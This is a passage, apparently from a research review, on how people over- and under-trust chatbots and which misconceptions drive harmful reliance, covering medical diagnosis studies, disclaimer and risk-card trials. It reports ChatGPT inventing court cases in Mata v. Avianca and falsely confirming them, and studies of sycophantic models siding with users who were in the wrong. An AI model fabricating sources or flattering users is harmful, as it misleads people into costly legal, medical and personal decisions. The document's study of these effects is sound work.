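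The most detailed counts come from an AI that classifies images rather than a language model. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026), 13 clinicians diagnosed 100 ear images, then repeated the task three months later with the AI's diagnosis on screen. The AI was right on 95% of the images. With its help, three professors' accuracy rose from 79% to 90%, while the accuracy of five senior residents (doctors still in specialist training) rose from 65% to 94%. When the AI disagreed with their first diagnosis, the professors rejected its advice 34% of the time and the senior residents 16%.

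The professors were right in only 11 of the 26 cases where they rejected the AI's advice. The published counts imply that the AI was right in just 13 to 15 of those cases, so accepting its advice every time would have gained the professors at most four correct diagnoses in 300. They lost more by changing correct first diagnoses that matched the AI's. In at least 12 such cases, they switched to a wrong diagnosis at the second reading, even though they could see the AI's correct one. Yi and colleagues attribute such changes to ordinary variation between readings. Whatever the cause, the professors did not make full use of correct advice. The comparison with residents is tentative because there were only three professors.

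Other studies also show people trusting AI too little, though this is hard to judge. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, which studied another image-reading AI, examiners disregarded a correct suggestion and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. In *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*, three critical care doctors agreed with a language model's recommendation in only 65% of the cases they reviewed, although 95% of the recommendations followed medical guidelines. But the doctors found clinically important information missing in 30% of cases and significant errors in 15%, so some of their objections were justified.

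### Beliefs that have gone out of date

Some people dismiss chatbots because they "only autocomplete", one of the half-truths in Lin's taxonomy. The phrase describes how a model produces text, but this does not limit what the text can contain, since even a correct proof is a sequence of tokens.

The belief that chatbots cannot do mathematics was once fair. Early chatbots often got simple sums wrong and could not use a calculator. Models have since become much better at mathematics, as the FrontierMath result mentioned earlier shows, and many products can also pass calculations to other software.

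Mistaken beliefs that chatbots cannot do something probably last because they keep people from seeing the evidence against them. Someone who thinks that chatbots cannot do sums has no reason to give one a sum. In Pew Research Center's February survey, 67% of non-users said they were not too likely or not at all likely to use a chatbot in the next year. People who trust chatbots too much can at least discover this when an answer fails.

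An outdated belief does more harm as the models improve. If the chatbot in the earlier example improves to 95 right answers in 100, user A's loss falls from 240 to 60. The person who gets 60 questions right alone and refuses to ask the chatbot still loses 480, so refusing now adds 420 to their loss instead of 240. No study appears to have measured this harm outside invented examples, or how many people avoid chatbots because of these particular beliefs.

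### A possible cost in medicine

Results from medicine suggest how much people could lose by trusting chatbots too little. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study, published in *Science* in October, of a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO. The system runs a panel of AI "doctors" that propose diagnoses, choose questions and tests, debate the results and check the conclusion. A Korean news report, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), gives the main results. On 304 very difficult published cases, the system was right 83% of the time. Generalist doctors were right 36% of the time with textbooks and internet search, and 22% without. On emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and doctors 47%.

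If those figures held in practice, a generalist who refused to consult the system would make 47 fewer correct diagnoses in every 100 of the hardest cases. This is an upper limit because, according to the same report, specialists or teams normally handle such cases, and the doctors in the comparison were generalists. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the study was a simulation and did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft is now taking the system to a Boston hospital for a study.

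These results don't justify a patient's trust in whichever chatbot is on their phone. Begeek's *DxO : l’IA de Microsoft affiche des résultats prometteurs pour le diagnostic médical* (2026) reports that the system's performance depends heavily on its underlying model. In the simulation, the system could also ask for and receive findings and test results. A person at home cannot order a scan and may not know which symptoms to mention, which may be why members of the public did worse than the models alone in the ten medical scenarios described earlier.

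Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a study from April in which an OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors, including on the records of real emergency patients. That is a good reason for doctors to consider a second opinion from such a model, though the patients had already been treated and the model's advice did not affect their care.

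### What people say and what they do

Polls can make the public look more distrustful of chatbots than it is. In a Pew Research Center survey, 40% of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 71% expected it to make their personal information less secure. Yet 49% used chatbots. Jeffrey Gottfried of Pew, quoted in The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*, said of Americans, "They may use it, but they're still highly skeptical of it".

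A person can think that AI will eliminate jobs and still think that it explains a tax form correctly. When the survey asked chatbot users about themselves, 58% said that chatbots made them better informed and 10% said that chatbots made them less informed.

Experiments find the same gap between opinion and action. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) had people rank stocks before and after reading an AI's argument. Those who had disagreed most with the AI's ranking moved furthest towards it, although they also had the most room to move. The study concludes that scepticism is different from resistance. A good opinion of AI may have just as little effect on what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants judged AI advisers more rational and trustworthy than human ones, but their donations were no different from those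 of people who had talked to a human or to nobody. Asking people whether they trust AI is therefore a poor way to find out who relies on it too little.

### Too much and too little trust in one person

The same person can trust a chatbot too little on tasks it does well and too much on tasks it does badly. Suppose user D asks for 50 calculations and 50 obscure legal details. The chatbot gets 49 of the calculations right (98%) but only 31 of the legal details (62%). D has heard that chatbots cannot do mathematics and thinks of them as a good legal library, so D is 62% confident in each calculation and 98% confident in each legal detail. D's average confidence is 80%, and 80 of the 100 answers are right. The simplest measure of D's trust, average confidence minus accuracy, is therefore zero, which wrongly suggests that D's trust is perfect.

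With the same costs as before, checking is worthwhile below 75% confidence. D therefore checks all the calculations and none of the legal details.

| D's confidence | Answers checked | Cost of checks | Cost of missed errors | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62% in calculations, 98% in legal details | 50 calculations | 150 | 228 | 378 |
| Ten points lower in everything | 50 calculations | 150 | 228 | 378 |
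| 25 points lower in everything | All 100 | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| 98% in calculations, 62% in legal details | 50 legal details | 150 | 12 | 162 |

A message that only tells people to be careful would lower D's confidence in everything. If the drop is small, D's behavior doesn't change. If it is larger, D starts checking the legal details but still wastes effort on the calculations. D could also stop asking for calculations altogether, which would be worse if D is bad at arithmetic. To reduce the loss to 162, a message has to raise D's trust in the calculations and lower D's trust in the legal details.

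## Which misconceptions lead to harmful reliance

A message for the public has room to correct only a few false beliefs about chatbots, and some false beliefs are harmless. For example, someone who thinks programmers wrote a chatbot's grammar rules may use it as sensibly as someone who knows they didn't.

### Four tests for a critical gap

A false belief is a critical gap if many people hold it, it changes what they do with answers, their actions lead to costly errors, and a message can correct it. The benefit of including a correction is roughly a product:

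benefit per person = share who hold the belief × share of holders whom the message corrects × share of those who then act differently × average loss avoided

A belief that completely fails one test is therefore not worth including, no matter how well it does on the others. The last term subtracts the effort of any extra checking, so it can be negative, as when a general warning led user A to check everything.

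The evidence that misconceptions lead to harmful reliance varies in strength. In an experiment, researchers randomly assign people to different conditions and compare what they do. A correlation shows only that people who hold a belief behave differently, and something else, such as education, may explain the difference. An anecdote or case report shows that something can happen. Very few experiments change people's beliefs. Most change the chatbot, for example by making it more flattering, so researchers have to infer what participants believed.

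### The belief that chatbots retrieve verified facts

In the Searchlight survey, 45% of American adults thought that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database. This belief gives people a reason to accept an exact date or citation, but it is not certain that the belief changes what they do. Rismanchian and colleagues found that students who knew more about generative AI overestimated chatbots less, but this is a correlation, and their test covered much more than this belief.

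No experiment appears to have changed this belief in a randomly chosen group and measured the effect on reliance. The second video experiment by Chen and colleagues comes closest, because one of its three videos, the machine video, explained how language models generate text. The 604 participants watched one of the videos or none, then answered eight factual questions. For each question, they saw an answer from a fictitious model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half of its explanations contradicted themselves.

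People gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, whichever video they had seen. Across all groups, agreement was 85% when the explanation was consistent and 62% when it contradicted itself. The drop was larger among those who had watched the machine video, from 87% to 57%. Learning how a model generates text seems to have made people warier of visible flaws. But most fabrications have no visible flaw, and participants as a whole agreed with Theta 80% of the time when it was wrong and 71% of the time when it was right.

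People who know less about AI tend to be more willing to use it. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found this pattern in data from several countries and in six further studies. A higher opinion of AI's abilities did not explain it. People with less knowledge were more likely to see AI as magical and to feel awe when it did something that seems to require human qualities. If that awe explains their willingness, a lesson on how chatbots work might reduce use by removing the awe, without helping anyone decide which answers to check. The findings concern willingness to use AI, not acceptance of its wrong answers.

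### Fabricated court cases

The best-known example of harm from this belief is *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline in a New York court. One of the passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT for research, and in 2023 they filed a brief citing court decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers could not find the decisions, the passenger's lawyers submitted what looked like the text of them, which ChatGPT had also made up. The judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

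The lawyer told the court that he had thought ChatGPT was a kind of super search engine and had not realised that it could invent cases. He had enough doubt to ask ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, but he accepted its reply that it was. He was acting on a second false belief, that a chatbot can reliably confirm its own answers. Some participants in the experiment by Liu and colleagues acted on the same belief.

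The case does not prove that either belief caused the filing. The lawyer described his beliefs while facing a penalty, and an honest misunderstanding was a good defence. His firm's legal database also gave him limited access to federal cases, so checking was harder for him than for many lawyers. Lawyers who held the same beliefs but looked up the cases they cited never made the news, so this case cannot show how often the beliefs lead to harm.

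Ignorance is a weaker explanation for cases after *Mata*, because many of the lawyers who filed fabricated citations had probably heard of the danger and still did not check. Blanchard and colleagues report that courts in several jurisdictions have sanctioned lawyers over such citations, treating them as failures to verify rather than excusable errors by a tool.

The belief that a chatbot can vouch for its own answers is particularly harmful because it affects people who are already suspicious. It should also be fairly easy to correct, since people can replace it with the simple rule of checking somewhere else. No experiment seems to have tested this rule on its own.

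### Fluent and detailed answers

Experiments by Steyvers and colleagues give good evidence that longer explanations make readers more confident without making them more accurate. But this effect may not come from a mistaken belief about length, because a person can agree that long answers are no more reliable than short ones and still find a long answer convincing.

Blanchard and colleagues describe similar effects on behavior in their review. Explanations alone can increase people's reliance on both right and wrong answers, while cited sources and noticeable inconsistencies are associated with less reliance on wrong ones. They suggest that an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. If this feeling is what increases reliance, telling people that fluent text can be wrong may do little to help. A message could instead tell them what to look for, such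 as a source they can open.

### Skill on a hard task as a sign of skill on an easier one

Anyone who can do calculus can normally add, so people reasonably infer easy skills from hard ones when they judge each other. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured how people make such inferences about language models. Participants saw a question and estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer it correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The study collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including law, chemistry and logic puzzles.

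Most random pairs of questions did not change anyone's estimate, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that were likely to. They also trained a small language model to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and it achieved an AUC of 0.81, against 0.60 for a method that used only whether the earlier answer was right. This means people generalise in fairly consistent ways. They also react more to failure. The predicted chance of a revision averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

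Some of the inferences were wrong in the way we would expect from this misconception. People who saw Llama-2, an older model, correctly answer an economics question that involved a calculation became more confident that it could do plain arithmetic, but it got the arithmetic wrong. Others saw it correctly track which players had swapped positions in a football team, but it failed on an almost identical problem.

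Vafa and colleagues use a simple example to show how such inferences can make a more capable model worse in practice. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the easier single-variable kind. A user who recognizes the first model's limits asks it only for arithmetic and gets no errors. A user who concludes that the second model can do all mathematics, and asks it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem, gets wrong answers to a third of them.

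To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers scored how well people's expectations matched the answers of eight models:

score = average of [y × b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)] / average of [y + α(1 − y)]

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is a person's estimate of the probability that it will answer correctly, and α is the weight on wrong answers. Each α corresponds to someone who uses the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α). When this threshold was 50%, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, had the worst, 0.466. When it was 99%, Alpaca scored higher than GPT-4, 0.392 to 0.379.

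Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can do worse when mistakes have serious consequences, but the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. At the 99% threshold, α is 99, so the score is almost entirely the average doubt (1 − b) about questions the model gets wrong. People would be about 62% confident in GPT-4 on those questions and about 61% confident in Alpaca. Dividing by the weighted number of errors also removes most of GPT-4's advantage from making fewer errors. The result therefore shows that people are no better at anticipating a strong model's errors than a weak one's, but not that they would be harmed more by using the strong one. This part of the study also took people's expectations from the trained predictor, not directly from participants.

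*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) similarly found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after they see evidence to the contrary. In later experiments by the economists Dreyfuss and Raux, people treated an AI's failures on tasks humans find easy, and its successes on tasks humans find hard, as strong evidence about its overall ability. Judging overall ability this way can therefore also cause undertrust, as when someone sees a chatbot miscount letters and decides it cannot help with a contract.

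Vafa and colleagues measured expectations well in these experiments, but they did not let participants hand a task to a model and face the consequences. Correcting the belief is hard, because knowing that a model's abilities are uneven doesn't tell people which tasks it does badly. Blanchard and colleagues report that descriptions of where an AI tends to fail helped people in one study across three kinds of task, but such descriptions need updating as models change.

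### Waiting for the chatbot to ask

Doctors ask patients questions because patients often don't know which details matter. A chatbot user who expects the same may mention only one symptom, and the chatbot may not ask about others.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial mentioned earlier, in which members of the public used chatbots for medical advice. The researchers gave 1,298 British adults one or two of ten everyday scenarios each and asked them to choose the right level of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and to name the conditions that might be responsible. They randomly assigned participants to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that used any source they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to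 a trusted website, usually that of the National Health Service.

When the models received the full scenario directly, they chose the right level of care in 56.3% of cases on average. People who used the models chose it in less than 44.2% of cases, no better than the control group. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people who used the models, which implies success rates of roughly 47% for the control group and about a third for the model users.

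| Stage | Cases with at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Model's replies in conversation with a participant | About 69% |
| Participant's final answer | Less than 34.5% |

Missing information explains part of the first fall in the table. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that left out necessary details, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those. In the second, larger fall, many participants saw a relevant condition on screen but left it out of their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation. Of these suggestions, 34% were right, compared with 39% of the conditions in participants' final answers, so participants were barely able to tell the right suggestions from the wrong ones. A chatbot that asked every necessary question would have addressed only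 the first fall, about 26 of the 60 points lost.

The trial is strong evidence that access to these models did not help people with these scenarios, but weaker evidence about the misconception, because nobody asked participants whether they expected the chatbot to ask for missing details. Some may have left out a symptom because it seemed irrelevant or because typing it took effort. Participants were also describing invented symptoms for a fixed payment of £2.25. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask more questions.

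Errors like these can do serious harm. Participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the scenario was. Two people sent very similar messages about symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Users can therefore get a bad answer even when they give the chatbot complete information.

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) is a case report about a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months, and he went to hospital with paranoia and then hallucinations caused by bromide poisoning. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, but not in food. When the doctors asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride,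 its reply included bromide and noted that context matters, but it did not ask why they wanted to know.

The doctors never saw the man's own conversation, so they could not tell what he had typed or whether he had ignored a warning or question from ChatGPT. The report shows that a chemically correct answer can be dangerous when the purpose behind the question is unstated, but it can't show that he expected the chatbot to ask about his purpose.

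### Agreement as independent confirmation

Chatbots tend to lean towards the user's stated view, so their agreement is weaker evidence than that of a friend who has thought about the question separately. People who don't know this may treat a chatbot's agreement as a second opinion.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines how sycophantic AI affects people in personal conflicts. The researchers first compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. When given 2,000 posts from an online forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

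They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how much higher or lower ratings were, on a seven-point scale, after sycophantic replies than after critical ones.

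| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, 804 people | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, 801 people | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real dispute, 800 people | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had read critical replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read sycophantic ones. Participants still rated the sycophantic replies higher in quality and were more willing to use the same adviser again.

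General scepticism about AI did not protect participants. In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that the same reply came from an AI. People trusted the AI less, but its replies affected their judgement just as much. Some participants described sycophantic chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and sycophancy had a stronger effect on participants who saw the adviser as objective. This link is the most direct evidence that the misconception itself matters, but it is only correlational, because the researchers measured how objective participants thought the adviser was and did not vary it.

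The experiments compared sycophantic replies with critical ones but had no neutral replies and no group without advice, so they cannot show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) did include a group without a chatbot, and its results are more reassuring. In the study, 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. They said which way they were leaning, then talked to an ordinary chatbot, a more sycophantic one or none. The ordinary chatbot was also sycophantic, making 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet it brought the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, and made answers more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers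 asked to predict the result, 82% expected the choices to move further apart.

The more sycophantic chatbot narrowed the differences between people's choices less, but it did not widen them compared with using no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and discount it, but still learn from the facts and counterarguments the chatbot mentions. People who rarely used AI benefited less, perhaps because they discounted the flattery too little.

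The two studies are compatible because sycophancy can make a chatbot's advice worse but still better than no advice. The subject may also matter, because a chatbot can contribute facts to an investment task, while someone describing a quarrel tells it only one side of the story. People should therefore be most careful about a chatbot's agreement when they ask whether they behaved well.

Smaller studies give mixed evidence on whether a chatbot's sycophancy affects users' beliefs. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) tested novices' understanding before and after they solved problems with a chatbot, and found that a less sycophantic chatbot turned more of their wrong beliefs into neutral or correct ones. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people became more confident in their opinions after discussing them with a chatbot, but the increase did not differ significantly between an objective version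 and two sycophantic ones. They rated the objective version as less respectful (3.66 out of 5) than the most sycophantic one (4.47).

It is unclear how much knowing about sycophancy helps. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulated users who, unlike real people, always updated their beliefs by the laws of probability. Those who suspected that the chatbot might be sycophantic were much less likely to become convinced of something false, but the risk did not disappear. It may be more practical to ask questions without revealing an opinion, or to ask for the other person's side of a dispute.

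### A mind that cares about the user

In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) found little sign that people who think a chatbot has feelings trust it too much on factual questions. They asked 410 American adults to rate ChatGPT's capacity for consciousness and for 20 mental states. Participants also answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. They could change each answer after seeing what they thought was ChatGPT's choice, which actually came from earlier participants.

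When the advice disagreed with their first answer, participants switched 58% of the time. People who thought ChatGPT was more intelligent, for example better at reasoning or remembering, switched more often, while those who attributed more emotions to it switched slightly less often. The correlation between belief in ChatGPT's consciousness and taking advice was −0.10, with strong evidence against a positive correlation. But people who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT said they trusted it more in general.

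In the same study, following advice hardly changed participants' accuracy, which went from 62.7% to 63.1%. The advice was right 62.5% of the time, about as often as their own first answers. People who received more accurate advice did not follow it significantly more often.

These are correlations, but the experiment by Chen and colleagues is consistent with them. Their companion video led people to attribute greater mental capacities to language models, but participants who watched it agreed with Theta 77% of the time, compared with 76% for those who watched no video. In one of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, making a reply warm and human-like also did not change how it affected people's judgments of a dispute.

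None of these studies measured whether people think a chatbot cares about them, and population questions are a poor test of that belief. That belief may matter much more to someone who is lonely or in distress. Cheng and colleagues cite reports that link sycophantic chatbots to delusions, self-harm and suicide, but these cases cannot separate the effect of believing that a chatbot cares from the effects of illness, isolation or what the chatbot wrote. For ordinary factual questions, overestimating a chatbot's intelligence appears to be the more important misconception.

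### Effort, time pressure and habit

People may rely on wrong answers mainly because checking is tedious rather than because they hold misconceptions, in which case correcting their beliefs would change little. Many users already know that chatbots make mistakes. One of CNTI's interviewees saw no need to check because they could always do it later, which is closer to procrastination than to a false belief. Habit can have the same effect, because someone who has accepted fifty good answers may no longer think to check the next one.

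There is good experimental evidence that effort affects how often people accept wrong AI suggestions. In maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, reviewed by Blanchard and colleagues, a simulated AI suggested the way out. How often people accepted wrong suggestions depended on how hard the task and the explanation were, and on how much money was at stake. Effort is probably not the whole explanation, since people in Shaw and Nave's third experiment still followed wrong answers despite pay and feedback.

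Under the checking rule, beliefs and effort can both affect whether someone checks an answer. Suppose a false belief makes someone 95% confident in answers that are right only 80% of the time, and they lose 20 units from an unnoticed error. They expect to lose 1 unit by not checking. Correcting the belief raises the expected loss to 4 units. If checking takes 3 units of effort, they will check once the belief is corrected. If they are in a hurry and checking takes 5 units, they still won't check, however well they understand chatbots. But if a link to the right page reduces the effort to 0.5 units, they will check even with the false belief.

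A study that varied both people's beliefs about a chatbot and the effort needed to check its answers would show how much each contributes to harmful reliance, but none appears to exist. Until one does, it is safer to favour corrections that also give people a quick way to check answers, since these should help whether the main problem is false beliefs or the effort of checking.

### Ranking the candidates

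The ranking below is a judgement because most terms in the formula for the benefit of a correction have no reliable numbers. The belief in verified facts comes first because it is the only one that a national survey has shown to be common, and because acting on a fabricated detail can do serious harm. Someone who gave more weight to experiments would put the belief about agreement first. The belief about fluent answers has better evidence than the belief that a chatbot can confirm its own answers, but it ranks lower because it is probably harder to correct.

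| Rank | Belief | Common? | Changes what people do? | Costly errors? | Correctable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The chatbot retrieves verified facts | Yes, 45% in one US survey | Probably (correlations, court cases and a related experiment) | Yes, especially in law and health | Partly |
| 2 | It will ask for whatever it needs | Probably, but unmeasured | Probably (conversations in the medical trial and one case report) | Yes, especially in health | Probably, with a simple instruction, but untested |
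| 3 | Its agreement is independent confirmation | Probably, but unmeasured | Yes for sycophantic replies (experiments), probably for the belief (correlation) | Yes in personal conflicts, less clear elsewhere | Partly, but tested only in simulations |
| 4 | It can vouch for its own answer | Unknown | Sometimes (observation and anecdotes) | Yes, when it replaces a real check | Probably, with a simple rule, but untested |
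| 5 | Fluent or detailed answers are accurate | Probably | Yes (experiments on confidence and reliance) | Depends on the question | Doubtful |
| 6 | Skill on a hard task implies skill on an easier one | Probably (experiments on expectations) | Plausible, but not tested directly | Yes, through both overtrust and undertrust | Difficult, because weaknesses change |
| 7 | It has a mind that cares about the user | Unknown | Apparently not for factual questions (correlations and an experiment), unknown for emotional support | Rarely, but possibly grave | Unknown |

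## Whether warnings and lessons improve trust

Very few researchers have tested a message meant to correct a specific belief about chatbots. They have tested broader messages, including company disclaimers, instructions to be sceptical, cards that describe risks, and lessons lasting from a few minutes to twenty hours. People receive these messages before, or separately from, any particular answer. A message helps people tell right answers from wrong ones if it widens the gap between the share of right answers they accept and the share of wrong answers they accept. If both shares fall by the same amount, the message has only made people more cautious.

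### The standard disclaimer

In June 2023, ChatGPT's opening screen showed a warning that the chatbot might "occasionally" produce incorrect, harmful or biased content and had limited knowledge of events after 2021. In *How Should Companies Communicate the Risks of Large Language Models to Users?*, Cleaveland and Newman (2023) contrasted this warning with OpenAI's 60-page document on the risks of GPT-4, which they thought unlikely to be relevant to an average user. Products such as ChatGPT and Gemini now show one short line below the conversation, similar to "AI can make mistakes". Because that line is the same under every answer, it can only change how cautious people are in general.

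*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kiyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026), a randomised trial in *Medical Education*, tested this warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. Students read three short cases and chose between two diagnoses for each. They then read an argument for the other diagnosis, attributed to ChatGPT, and could switch. One group also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that users should check important information. Students switched 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

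The word "fail" in the title is a little too strong, because the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59. If 15.3% of students switch without a warning, the true figure with one could be from about 8% to 32%. These students also gave the advice about half the weight that people gave to advice in earlier research, and Kiyak and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's credibility was already too low to fall much further. The same warning might have more effect on people who accept most of what they read.

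The trial could not measure whether students could tell good advice from bad, because every case was designed to fit both diagnoses and the advice always disagreed with the student. The warning may have made students think harder. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who had seen the warning explained why they disagreed with the AI, compared with 51% of those who had not seen it, but this difference could be due to chance.

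A trial by Bo and colleagues, summarised in a review by Blanchard and colleagues, came closer to measuring whether people can tell when to rely on a language model's advice. It gave 400 people such advice on logic problems and on estimating numbers from images, and tested a permanent disclaimer and two changes to how the advice appeared. All three reduced overreliance in at least some conditions, but they generally did not make people better at telling when to rely on the advice. In some conditions, people even became more confident after relying on it badly. The review also covers a study by Spearing and colleagues, in which a message discrediting AI as a source lowered people's general trust in AI but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific false claims that an AI had written.

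### Telling people to be sceptical

A more forceful instruction does not seem to work better. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) had 131 people classify images, first alone and later with made-up advice that was presented as coming from an AI. Some sorted geometric shapes into two types, and others judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated. The advice was right about 90% of the time, except in a middle phase when its accuracy fell in steps to 45%.

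Everyone learned that the AI performed well but made some errors. The researchers also told one group that human intuition is a useful guide to those errors, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. In this group, people's final answers matched 85% of the right advice and 44% of the wrong advice, compared with 86% and 46% in the other group. A more detailed analysis found that the group told to be cautious gained less from right advice, while any reduction in harm from wrong advice was too small to distinguish from chance. The results favoured the extra instruction in only one of the experiment's four versions.

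The advice in this study was a label with no reasons. Chatbot answers usually contain more for a sceptical reader to examine, so telling people to be sceptical might work somewhat better with chatbots.

### Risk cards for health questions

Describing what can go wrong might help more than a general warning. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 500 US adults in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*. They randomly assigned 116 to a baseline group whose only warning was the line "AI can make mistakes" below some sample conversations. The other 384 first worked through a set of cards. Each risk card named and briefly explained a risk, and showed a health conversation with a faulty reply and the reason it was faulty.

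Two of the four sets of cards covered risks of language models in general, and two covered risks specific to health. In each pair, one set also explained the causes, for example that models generate text by probability and that their output is hard to trace to a source. Everyone then saw the same five conversations, with replies from GPT-5.2 about pre-diabetes, low mood, loneliness, knee arthritis and healthy eating, and answered questions about trust.

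Trust averaged 2.73 on a five-point scale among people who had seen cards and 3.13 in the baseline group, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. If we pick one person at random from each group, the one who saw the cards will be less trusting about 62% of the time. Health-specific cards lowered trust by 0.26 standard deviations more than general ones, even though the general cards also used health conversations as examples.

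Explaining the causes had no clear added effect on trust (p = .071). A second statistical test gave p = .046, so there may be a small effect, but the study does not establish one. The cards did not make people more confident in deciding when to rely on a chatbot. Average confidence was 3.85 out of 5 with cards and 3.97 without, and neither the health focus nor the explanations changed it.

### Differences between people and tasks

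Before the cards, participants answered two factual questions about language models. In the baseline group, those who knew least trusted chatbots most and were most confident about when to use them. The cards narrowed these gaps. The published coefficients imply that trust fell by about 0.7 points among people who got both questions wrong and by 0.1 points among those who got both right. Confidence fell by about 0.6 points in the first group and rose by about 0.3 in the second. Confidence also fell most among people who said they do not enjoy difficult thinking.

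Some of these differences may be chance findings. Zhou and colleagues report testing ten combinations of a personal trait and an outcome, and a strict correction for ten tests requires a p-value below .005. Only the link between knowledge and confidence (p = .001) meets that threshold; the p-value for the link between knowledge and trust is .033.

The researchers also asked people how comfortable they would be using a chatbot, and how comfortable using an ordinary search engine, for each of five tasks. The table shows how the cards changed people's comfort with the chatbot relative to search.

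| Task | Change in standard deviations | p |
|---|---|---|
| Living with a condition or impairment | −0.30 | .008 |
| Medical questions | −0.29 | .006 |
| Mental health support | −0.25 | .055 |
| Healthy lifestyle advice | −0.11 | .441 |
| Emotional companionship | −0.07 | .596 |

Companionship was the only task for which people preferred a chatbot to a search engine whether or not they had seen the cards. Someone who wants company may not care much about factual errors, and a list of web pages is a poor substitute for a conversation. A message about factual errors will therefore probably have little effect on people who use a chatbot because they are lonely.

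### Whether lower trust was an improvement

Zhou and colleagues describe the cards as correcting misplaced trust, because they brought less informed people closer to the views of better informed ones. This assumes that the better informed group trusted chatbots about the right amount, but the study did not measure whether participants relied on right answers and rejected wrong ones. The fall in trust from 3.13 to 2.73 could have moved it closer to the chatbots' real accuracy or further away. The trust scale also covers more than accuracy, since it includes willingness to give a chatbot one's name and address.

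The results on confidence are just as ambiguous. The researchers predicted that confidence would rise, but people who overestimate their own judgement should become less confident. The drop in confidence among people who knew little about language models may therefore have been an improvement.

Participants' written comments suggest that the cards gave them little idea of what to do. Many wrote that people should verify important information, but they rarely said what they would verify or how. Some did not believe the examples. One objected, "This AI gives substantially worse responses than any I have used". Others drew false conclusions. One thought an example about privacy showed that an AI could retrieve a real person's medical records.

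These problems may come partly from how the researchers chose the content. They took the cards from two published lists of risks that were not written for the general public, and largely kept the original wording. Under the mental models method, they would have begun with interviews, and think-aloud sessions would probably have revealed the misreading about medical records. The study therefore tests a careful set of warnings, but not a message built around critical gaps.

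### Short lessons

People with more background knowledge of AI seem less prone to both overreliance and underreliance on it. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) cites this finding from research by Horowitz and Kahn, but it is only a correlation.

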